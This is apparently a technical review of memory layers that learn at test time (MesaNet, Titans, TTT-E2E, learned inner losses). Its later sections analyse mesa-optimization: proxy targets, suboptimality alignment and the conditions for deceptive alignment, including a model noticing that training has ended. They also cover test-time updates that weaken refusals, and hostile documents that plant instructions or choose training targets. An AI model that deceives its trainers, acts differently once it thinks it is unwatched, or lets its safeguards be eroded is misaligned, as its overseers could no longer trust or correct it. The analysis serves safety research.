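On a toy translation task, both versions reached zero error even in the hardest setting, and the learned write took less time to train.

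The bAbI result is good evidence that one gradient step on squared error is not the best way to write to a deep memory. But it doesn't show which part of the learned write helps, because MNM-p has extra networks and can use a separate step size for each layer. A gradient write with several steps might have narrowed the gap. Munkhdalai and colleagues also didn't test the trained write rule on tasks or memories it hadn't trained with. When they let the outer loop learn the memory's starting weights, the model overfitted severely, so they used fixed random weights. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, needed learned starting weights to keep training stable.

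Learned update rules have since become much stronger in reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues trained a network that turns an agent's experience into targets for its policy and its predictions. The rule they discovered on Atari games outperformed existing hand-designed rules on those games and transferred well to benchmarks that were not used to discover it. Here too, the outer loop learned the targets, and people chose how to measure the agent's distance from them.

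The self-modifying Titans in *Nested Learning* pass each value through a memory to generate that memory's own training target, and use other memories to produce the keys, step sizes and retention gates. All of these memories still train on a hand-written squared-error loss.

### Inner learning that nobody built

In all these systems, people set up an inner loop and let training fill in parts of it. The Transformers that von Oswald and colleagues studied in 2023 had no designed inner loop. Their training sequences came from simple dynamical systems of the form

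sₜ₊₁ = W*sₜ + noise

where W* is a random orthogonal matrix, new for every sequence. No single W* is worth memorizing, so a good model has to estimate the matrix from the part of the sequence it has already read. In harder versions, the model received only part of the state, or the state passed through a nonlinear network at each step. The outer loss was the squared error in predicting the next observation.

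The natural way to estimate W* is to find a matrix Φ that minimizes

Lₜ(Φ) = ½Σᵢ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

over the observations so far. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a linear attention layer can take one gradient step on this loss, provided that each token's vector contains both the current and the previous observation. The previous observation then serves as the key and the current one as the value, as in the "Hakuna Matata" example.

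The evidence that trained models do this is strongest for the simplest models. A single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly the weights in the proof, and its error converged to that of one gradient step with the best step size. In models with six such layers, the trained weights were so structured that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with almost no change in performance.

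For complete Transformers with softmax attention, the evidence is less direct:

- The first layer combines neighboring observations in one vector, which later layers would need for the gradient step.
- A linear probe (a simple predictor trained on the network's internal activity) can predict the next observation more accurately from each successive layer.
- The error of a seven-layer model falls with context length almost exactly as it does for seven steps of a theoretical algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned that algorithm for its own best performance and not to match the Transformer.

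A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and different algorithms can produce similar error curves. Von Oswald and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that the model finds the most similar earlier observation and copies what followed it. This method gets much worse as the observations gain dimensions, while least squares hardly gets worse. Copying the best match also depends on the softmax, but when the observations had enough dimensions, they could replace any one softmax layer after the first with a linear one with little loss in performance.

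The trained models were then tested on a different task, with inputs and labels alternating in the sequence. They could learn from context how the labels depended on the inputs, but not as well as they should have. The inner learning process treats every neighboring pair as an example, so it also trains on predicting each new input from the unrelated label before it. This made the error rise early in the sequence before it fell. Training a single separator token and placing it between examples fixed much of the problem.

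### When gradient descent fails to appear

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out when training should produce this behavior. They analyzed one layer of linear attention on noiseless sequences xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W is a diagonal matrix that preserves each coordinate's magnitude.

Their main theorem is that training converges to one step of gradient descent from zero on the least-squares loss if the coordinates of the first vector are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments. The theorem assumes that the layer's weight matrices start out diagonal. In simulations with ordinary random starting weights, the trained matrices still became diagonal, though with a different step size for each coordinate.

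Even when gradient descent appears, its predictions can be poor. After a long context, the layer's prediction for a coordinate is the correct value multiplied by ax², where x is that coordinate's starting value and a is a constant that training has to choose once for all sequences. The average squared error is lowest at

a = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶]

If x follows a normal distribution with variance σ², this equals 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶), or 1/(5σ²). Since x² averages σ², the predictions average a fifth of the correct value, and more context doesn't help. The method works if every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, because x² is then the same for all sequences and one constant works for all of them.

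Zheng and colleagues proved that if every sequence starts from the same vector of ones, training ends in a solution other than plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that this solution is a variant of gradient descent that rescales and mixes the coordinates. When they kept the off-diagonal weights fixed during training, the model did learn plain gradient descent. Whether a model learns plain gradient descent therefore depends on details of its training data that seem unrelated to the task. The theorems cover only one linear layer, so they don't show what happens in the deeper models that von Oswald and colleagues trained.

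### Turning the discovered objective into a layer

If Transformers need many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves the problem exactly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues built one and called it the mesa-layer. At every token, its memory is the matrix that minimizes

½Σₛ‖vₛ − Wkₛ‖² + (1/2λ)‖W‖²

where the sum covers all tokens so far and the outer loop learns λ, which controls the penalty on large weights. On the synthetic sequences, one softmax attention layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed a seven-layer Transformer.

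The original mesa-layer was impractical for language modeling. It computed each solution from the previous one, so it couldn't process tokens in parallel during training, and it became numerically unstable if its memory was allowed to forget. In a language model with about 400 million parameters, it trained ten times more slowly than its successor, and its perplexity was about 23% higher because it couldn't use retention gates.

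That successor, MesaNet, keeps two running sums:

Gₜ = γₜGₜ₋₁ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜkₜᵀ

Here γₜ is the retention gate and βₜ sets the strength of the write. G is the memory of gated linear attention, and H records how the keys overlap. The layer's output for a query q is

o = Gₜ(Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹qₜ

where the learned diagonal matrix Λ plays the part of 1/λ. The inverse is the correction for overlapping keys that linear attention leaves out.

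In the Paris and Rome example, the retention gate shifts the memory's output toward the more recent value, Rome. With γ = 0.5, β = 1 and a negligible penalty, the output for the shared key after both writes is (0.3, 1.4)/1.5, or (0.20, 0.93). Without forgetting, it would be the plain average, (0.30, 0.90), and the delta rule gave (0.15, 0.70). If the Rome value appears again, the output moves to about (0.09, 0.97).

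Von Oswald and colleagues find (Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹qₜ without computing the inverse. They use the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Most of the computation in each step is multiplying Hₜ by a vector. This has the same form as linear attention, so existing fast code can handle many tokens in parallel. But with 30 solver steps, the layer does roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as gated linear attention.

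The billion-parameter models were trained on 50 billion tokens. The surrounding network was the same for every layer type, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each model. Scores in the table are percentages. The reasoning column covers only tests on which a longer attention window helps.

| Model | Reasoning | Recall from context | Unscrambling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
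| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer, 1,024-token window | 45.7 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
| Transformer, full attention | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 over six text collections, about the same as the Transformer. Gated DeltaNet, which takes one gradient step per token, had 13.87, and gated linear attention, which is equivalent to MesaNet with no solver steps, had 14.03. Solving the inner problem exactly is therefore slightly better than taking one gradient step. MesaNet does best early in a text, but the Transformer overtakes it later.

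When von Oswald and colleagues let the solver stop once its error was small enough, instead of running 30 steps for every token, it averaged about nine steps with no loss in performance. Cutting steps equally everywhere did hurt performance, mostly for tokens late in the text. In every layer, the problems the solver handled for one or two attention heads became harder as the text grew.

### Why large models keep simple formulas

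| | Learned loss | Learned write | Learning that emerges in Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training can shape | The whole loss, within the network's capacity | Targets and step sizes for every memory layer | Any algorithm that the layers can compute |
| Stability | Collapsed beyond its training length until outer training changed | Overfitted when starting weights were learned too | The algorithm depends on the training data |
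| Parallel training | Inner steps run in sequence, with gradients of gradients or many full runs | Memory layers update in parallel, tokens in sequence | All tokens in parallel |
| Transfer | New goals and network sizes | Not tested on new tasks | Worked on regression, with spurious pairs |

The usual explanation for simple formulas is that they require less computation. With a dot-product or squared-error loss and a memory matrix W, the update is linear in W, so programmers can rearrange a long series of writes into a few large matrix multiplications. Using a neural network as the loss would break this linearity, and the outer loop would have to differentiate through that network for every token in every layer.

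This can't be the whole explanation, though. A layer can compute all the gradients in a chunk together under any loss if it takes them at the chunk's starting weights. Yaad already does this with a learned threshold in its loss. A small loss network would be slower but would still allow parallel training.

The stronger reason is that a learned loss seems to offer little gain. The outer loop already sets the targets, step sizes and retention gates, which provide much of the benefit a learned loss could bring. Squared error and the dot product performed equally well in matched tests, and even an exact least-squares solution lowered perplexity by only 0.08 compared with Gated DeltaNet. A learned loss could also fail on texts longer than those in training, where memory layers are supposed to be most useful, and nobody could find the fault by reading the formula.

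MNM-p is the best counterexample, since its learned write cut the error on bAbI by more than 80% compared with a gradient write. But it used a deep memory, where a single gradient step stores information crudely, while most large models with fixed-size memories use a single matrix. Deep memories like those in Titans and Atlas would therefore be the best place to test learned writes again. None of the experiments with loss networks or learned writes described here involved a large language model, so simple formulas have prevailed without being tested against learned alternatives at that scale.

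## Whether a fixed inner loss limits mesa-objective divergence

Hand-written formulas have prevailed for practical reasons, but a formula that training can't change might also keep a model's inner objective from drifting. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility when they suggested building the optimizer into the model. They had in mind a powerful hand-written search paired with a network trained directly to predict the base objective. Training then penalizes a wrong prediction even when it would have led to good behavior.

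Key-value memories lack that check because the outer loop trains the value projection only through the effect of later reads on the output. A poor target can therefore persist as long as the outputs are correct. Hubinger and colleagues were cautious even about their own version, because training data doesn't determine what a learned model of the objective will predict in unfamiliar situations.

### Three candidates for the mesa-objective

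In a model with memory layers, "mesa-objective" could refer to

- the loss formula alone, such as ½‖f(k) − v‖² with k and v left open,
- the filled-in loss, meaning the formula together with the learned parts that determine, for any given text, what the memory has to output and how much each token counts,
- the network's objective, meaning whatever the model as a whole pursues, if it pursues anything.

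The formula for a fixed inner loss can't drift, but this leaves the question of mesa-objective divergence mostly open. Without keys and values, the formula doesn't refer to any text, so it can't be meaningfully compared with next-token prediction.

For a single layer, the filled-in loss is the better candidate for the mesa-objective as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because the inner loop follows its gradient. The match is imperfect, since they set aside optimizers produced by meta-learning, where optimizing is itself the task. Memory layers are a borderline case because the outer loop tunes a learning procedure, but the outer loss measures only predictions.

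The network's objective matters most for safety and is the hardest to determine. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a system uses internally, from the behavioral objective, which an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap, which has no internal objective, has a behavioral one. Someone studying a whole language model from the outside can infer only its behavioral objective and has to guess its mesa-objective, but anyone with the weights can compute a memory layer's filled-in loss for any text.

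### What the base loss discovers

In the MesaNet paper, von Oswald and colleagues say that next-token training discovers the test-time objectives but not the optimizers. The loss that MesaNet minimizes at token t is

½Σₛ ζₜₛ‖vₛ − Wkₛ‖² + a penalty on large weights

where ζₜₛ is the product of all the retention gates since token s. The designers chose the square, the sum and the linear memory. Outer training determines the keys, the values, the gates and the strength of the penalty.

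If training discovers objectives, one inner-loss formula should turn into different problems in different parts of the model, and it does. In almost every layer, von Oswald and colleagues found one group of attention heads whose condition number (a measure of how hard the equations are to solve) was large and grew as the text got longer, and another group whose condition number stayed low. The heads with the harder problems often had retention gates close to 1 whatever the input, so they forgot almost nothing. Training had evidently given some heads longer memories than others. But the condition number depends only on the keys, the gates and the penalty, so this finding doesn't show what the heads store.

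In the group's 2023 experiments, one model combined an attention layer with a mesa-layer, which was designed to solve regression problems. The attention layer learned to pair neighboring observations, and the mesa-layer fit those pairs. Training therefore determined which regression problem the mesa-layer solved.

The remark is therefore right about the filled-in loss but wrong about the formula. Its second half, about the optimizers, fits MesaNet better than most designs because MesaNet's loss has a single minimum and the solver gets very close to it, leaving little about the optimizer to learn. In Titans, the outer loop learns the functions that set the step size, momentum and decay, so it discovers part of the optimizer too.

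### The freedom that a fixed formula removes

In a matrix memory, the loss shapes each write −ηgkᵀ only through the vector g, which squared error sets to Wk − v. Suppose a learned loss would have produced some other vector g*. A squared-error layer makes exactly the same write if its value is

v = Wk − g*

If the earlier layers could compute Wk, the fixed formula would allow every write that a learned loss of this kind could make. In practice they can only approximate Wk, because the value comes from the layer's input, which doesn't include the current W. They can approximate it because W depends on text that they have also processed.

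Fixing the loss formula mainly stops the outer loop from choosing how a write depends on what the memory already holds. A squared-error write with a small enough step always moves the output towards the target, whereas a learned loss could amplify old content, as the two-parameter loss does when φ₁ is negative. This restriction is useful, but it leaves the outer loop free to choose what the memory stores.

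### A perfect fit to the wrong target

Hubinger and colleagues expect many mesa-optimizers to pursue a proxy, meaning something that correlated with the base objective in training. They describe proxies as a form of pre-computation, in which the base optimizer finds in advance what tends to help so that the inner optimizer doesn't have to compute it each time. The value projection θ_V plays this role in a memory layer. The inner loop can't determine what later text will require, so θ_V encodes what usually helped in training.

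For example, suppose a model reads a list of invoices and later has to identify the overdue ones. Each invoice reaches the memory layer as a vector with two entries. The first is 1 for an overdue invoice and −1 for a paid one. The second is 2 if the invoice has an asterisk and −2 if it doesn't, assuming that earlier layers produce a stronger signal for punctuation. In the training texts, every overdue invoice has an asterisk and no paid invoice does.

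Suppose the value θ_V x is a single number and each invoice has its own unit-length key, orthogonal to the others. The memory starts at zero, the step size is 1, and the model reads with the same key. The correct output is 1 for overdue and −1 for paid, and the outer loss is half the squared error. Every training vector is a multiple of (1, 2), so if θ_V starts at (0, 0), gradient descent can only move it along that direction, and it ends at (0.2, 0.4).

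| Invoice | Vector x | Target | Memory's output | Inner loss after the write | Correct output | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: overdue, asterisk | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar: paid, no asterisk | (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar: overdue, no asterisk | (1, −2) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Unfamiliar: paid, asterisk | (−1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 | 1.28 |

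If the unfamiliar invoices come from a company that uses asterisks for something else, the memory still matches its target exactly, but the answers have the wrong sign. With θ_V = (1, 0), all four answers would be right. But on the training texts, that projection produces the same memory, inner loss and outer loss as (0.2, 0.4), so nothing in the data favors it. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability.

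An ordinary classifier can fail in the same way. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares a misaligned mesa-optimizer to an image classifier that calls white animals dogs because that rule worked on its training data. The invoice failure doesn't require an inner loop, and a different inner loss wouldn't prevent it. The inner loop does make the memory as good at storing its target on unfamiliar text as on familiar text. Hubinger and colleagues warn about this kind of system, whose capabilities generalize but whose objective doesn't.

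A wrong target can also give the right results because the optimizer is weak. In the review example, training settled on a target of twice the true value because one inner step covered only half the distance. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment. The optimizer has the wrong objective, but a limitation in its search makes the results right until that limitation disappears. The LaCT models that got worse when Liu and colleagues gave them extra inner steps may be a real case. MesaNet is less exposed because its solver already gets close to the minimum during training.

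### What a readable loss lets people check

Because people wrote the formula for the inner loss, they can log its value at every token. In the invoice example, the logged value would be zero in all four rows, which is uninformative. The inner loss can be even harder to interpret in real models. Liu and colleagues' retrained models did about as well with gradient ascent as with descent, so a rising inner loss isn't necessarily a sign of trouble.

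A fuller log, recording each token's key, value, error and step size, would be more useful because researchers could change one value, rerun the text and see which later outputs change. In the invoice example, swapping the value of a line with an asterisk for that of a line without one would expose the proxy. Von Oswald and colleagues had no such log when they looked for an optimizer inside ordinary Transformers.

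This advantage of built-in optimizers depends less on the formula than on the layout of the layer, because a learned loss that takes the same keys and values would allow the same experiments. The fixed formula also lets anyone who has the key, the value and the memory calculate the write by hand. With either kind of layer, the meaning of a value's entries remains unknown in a language model, whose vectors lack the labels that the invoice vectors had.

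### No stake in later tokens

A key-value loss does rule out one worrying behavior of mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but when it later gets the chance, it scatters the dust again so it can keep sweeping.

A memory would do something similar if its writes made later targets easier to match. Writes can affect later targets. What the model reads from memory influences the text it generates, and that text returns as input. If the inner loop were minimizing its future losses, its gradient would include terms of the form

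(∂ℓₛ/∂vₛ)(dvₛ/dW)

for later tokens s, which measure how a change to the memory now would change the values it has to match later. The inner loop leaves these terms out. It treats keys and values as constants, so its gradient never favors a write because of what the write will do to later inputs.

The same property matters for deceptive alignment, the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues most. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that training won't change its objective, and pursues that objective once it is safe to do so. They list three conditions for this:

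- The model's objective must extend across parameter updates.
- The model must have some idea of the objective that training selects for.
- The model must expect the threat of modification to end.

A key-value loss meets none of the conditions for deceptive alignment. It scores one token, or a weighted set of past tokens, and contains no model of the training process, so a memory layer can't be deceptively aligned by itself.

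The objection is that the outer loop trains the projections through later reads, so values can contain forecasts of later tokens. In pretraining this is fairly harmless, because the text is already written and the outer loop can only reward writes that help predict it. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs influence what happens next. The outer loop can then favor values that lead the rest of the network to steer events, even though the inner loss is the same squared error as in pretraining.

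All three conditions could also hold for the network as a whole, with the objective in the frozen weights. A memory might help the network detect that training has ended. Hubinger and colleagues list longer running times and larger stores of memories among the differences between training and deployment that a model could detect. If a model trains on texts of 4,000 tokens and then reads one of a million tokens, its memory weights may reach states that never occurred in training. The frozen layers could respond to those states, though nobody has shown a model doing this.

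### Optimizers elsewhere in the network

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that built-in optimization reduces the benefit of learning another optimizer. For example, if a game-playing system already has a good tree search, learning a second search inside the network would improve its play less. The argument applies only when the built-in optimizer does the job that the learned one would have done. A memory that solves regression problems might replace the inner regression that ordinary Transformers learn, but it doesn't help with planning.

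Memory layers may even make mesa-optimizers more likely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an algorithm that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation, and that this favors mesa-optimization. Memory weights can hold intermediate results for an entire text. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss networks that keep state across separate episodes, which they considered completely hypothetical in 2019. A network with a memory layer that isn't reset between texts would keep state in this way.

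The evidence that training produces inner optimizers is still limited. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* argues that an earlier paper by von Oswald and colleagues explains little about large language models because it studied small models, usually with one layer, on toy problems. The 2023 experiments partly answer this objection by using deeper Transformers, but they still used synthetic sequences.

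The optimizer in those experiments fitted a linear model to the observations so far, and its objective did not concern the consequences of the network's outputs. The work is good evidence that training can produce a learning algorithm that nobody specified. A network that plans towards its own ends would also need an objective about the world, and training in these experiments did not select for one.

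The local losses don't reveal such an objective either. In a model with 24 memory layers with 16 heads each, 384 losses apply at each token, and each head's targets depend on what the layers below have just read from their memories.

### What the memory carries, and for how long

A memory trained with a loss that only measures storage can still store text that changes the model's behavior. If a long document contains an instruction or a persuasive argument, the memory may store it accurately, and it may affect the output of the frozen layers hundreds of thousands of tokens later. Models with ordinary attention have this problem too, but attention keeps a separate entry for each token, which people can trace back to the text, whereas a memory layer mixes everything into one set of weights.

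*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post about models that keep learning while in use, describes three ways such models could acquire new goals. It doesn't discuss key-value losses, but a fixed one would affect each of the three differently.

Deployment could act as a further phase of training that rewards whatever makes the model successful at its job, including dishonesty. A key-value loss largely prevents this because it doesn't measure success, so a memory write gets no extra weight for leading to a profitable lie.

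A model might also reflect on conflicts between its goals, settle on a new principle and save it to memory. A fixed inner loss does not prevent this, because a key-value loss treats goals and facts alike. For the same reason, it does not prevent goals from spreading between copies of a model through shared memory.

According to the post, all of these risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque than when they are bounded and legible. Updates are unbounded, in the post's sense, if they can move a model arbitrarily far from the version that people tested. Memory weights are opaque. The reset bounds them in the sense that every text starts from the tested weights W₀, but the inner loss does not bound them, because the memory would keep fitting new targets for as long as the text continued.

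Operators have reasons to stop resetting the memory between sessions. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, which discusses Titans, Knoche (2026) expects that companies might pay for models that train on internal documents, code and messages and keep their updated weights. Keeping the weights would also avoid recomputing the same memory for every session. However, it would raise costs, because a provider could no longer serve many users with one shared set of weights. A fixed loss formula can't prevent operators from keeping the memory, since doing so requires no change to the formula.

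Knoche's main safety concern is that many alignment methods assume frozen weights. A model that has learned to refuse a certain kind of request may later learn, during use, to classify the request as something else, so that the refusal no longer applies. One response would be to limit what online learning can modify. By that standard, which weights can change matters more than which loss is used. Titans updates an added memory network, while in Hope, the architecture from *Nested Learning*, almost all parameters can change during a session.

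Hope also weakens the argument for fixed losses because its self-modifying memories regenerate parts that an ordinary Titans layer keeps frozen. In Titans, these parts are the projections and the functions for step size and forgetting, and what an inspection finds about them before release remains true afterwards. In Hope, they change as the model reads, so the loss that the memory actually minimizes can drift during a single conversation while its formula stays the same.

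### When the inner loss is the pretraining loss

Tandon and colleagues' TTT-E2E seems to avoid most of these problems because its inner loss is next-token prediction, which involves no learned values that could follow a proxy. During pretraining, the inner and outer losses have the same formula and the same kind of target, so the mesa-objective is as close to the base objective as a designer could make it.

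However, post-training rewards helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests, so the base objective changes while the inner loss still rewards predicting the text. Suppose post-training reaches a minimum of its own loss P and takes no account of inner steps. The gradient of P is then zero, and a small inner step on the next-token loss ℓ changes P to about

P(W₀ − η∇ℓ) ≈ P(W₀) + ½η²∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of P. At a minimum the last term can't be negative. Averaged over the post-training tasks, a small inner step therefore leaves performance unchanged or makes it worse, and doubling the step size quadruples the damage. Performance on the text at hand may still improve, which is the reason for taking the step.

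*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that next-token updates on plain prompts weakened refusals in smaller post-trained models but had hardly any effect on larger ones. The original training of these models had not included inner steps. If post-training included them, the outer loop would minimize P after the update and could search for starting weights from which a step on the text leaves refusals intact. This would extend TTT-E2E's method of preparing starting weights for next-token prediction. As with any outer training, the result would be reliable only on texts like those in training.

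A next-token loss also gives the author of the text more influence than a key-value loss does. In a key-value layer, a frozen projection determines which part of each token the memory is trained to match. In TTT-E2E, the target is the next token, so the author of a document supplies every label the model trains on. A hostile author can therefore choose the training targets, even though the objective can't drift.

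### Learned losses under the same tests

The table compares a squared-error loss with a learned loss network, assuming that both use learned keys and values.

| Risk | Squared error | Learned loss |
|---|---|---|
| The targets follow a proxy | Yes | Yes |
| Another optimizer forms in the frozen layers | Yes | Yes |
| The memory stores content that changes behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Operators remove the reset | Yes | Yes |
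| Writes amplify what they should replace | Only if the steps are too large | Yes |
| The loss itself behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs | No | Yes |
| The loss contains a goal that nobody can read | Only through the targets | Yes |

The last three rows give the reasons for fixing the formula. The evolved loss of Houthooft and colleagues illustrates two of them. It could work without rewards as input, so the goal must have been represented in the loss network's weights. It also failed when training ran far beyond the length it had evolved for. Squared error can't fail in this way, but the learned step sizes used with it can, as they did in DeltaNet on long tables.

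The outer loop can adjust a learned loss until inner steps help the outer objective, so on familiar inputs a learned loss may agree with the base objective better than a fixed formula does. If the outer training also includes many kinds of shift, some of that agreement may carry over to unfamiliar inputs. A fixed formula confines drift to the targets and the frozen layers, but it doesn't improve the targets.

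### An experiment that would measure the difference

No published experiment appears to compare divergence under fixed and learned inner losses, and no published argument appears to address Titans and mesa-optimization. Safety discussions of Titans have been about continual learning. The results on length above come from different tasks and models, so they can't isolate the effect of the loss.

The invoice example suggests a direct test. The models would be small sequence models with a matrix memory in the first layer and no attention, so that everything the model knows about earlier records has to pass through the memory. Four versions would combine two choices:

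- The inner loss is either squared error or a small learned network that produces g from Wk and v. The network starts out reproducing squared error.
- The value projection is either learned or frozen at random numbers.

Each version needs perhaps 20 random seeds. The comparison should use checkpoints with equal outer loss on familiar data; otherwise, a version might seem to diverge more only because it learned the task less well.

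Every record would have a true status and a marker. The two would agree in 100%, 99% or 90% of training records and always disagree in the main test. The marker should be the stronger signal in half the runs and the weaker one in the rest, so that the results don't depend on which feature is easier to learn. In a second test, the marker and status would always agree, but the sequences would be 16 times as long as those in training.

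The main measurement is the share of writes that are harmful, meaning that they raise the outer loss. For each test record, the researchers would run the model with and without that record's write and ask it for the record's status. The inner loss can't be used for this comparison because a learned loss need not measure error. To locate the fault, they would replace the stored value with that of a record that has the same status and a matching marker. If the answer becomes correct, the original value carried the proxy; if it stays wrong, the fault lies in how later layers read the memory.

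Models this small can't reason about their own training, so the experiment would test for proxies and not for deceptive alignment. It could come out in three informative ways:

- Learned losses produce clearly more harmful writes than squared error when marker and status disagree, say by five percentage points or more, whether or not the value projection is learned. This would support the view that a fixed loss limits divergence.
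- The two losses differ by no more than the variation between seeds, while freezing the value projection changes the rate considerably. This would support the view that the targets matter and the formula doesn't.
- Learned losses do worse only on the longer sequences. A fixed formula would then make the memory more stable without bringing its objective any closer to the base objective.
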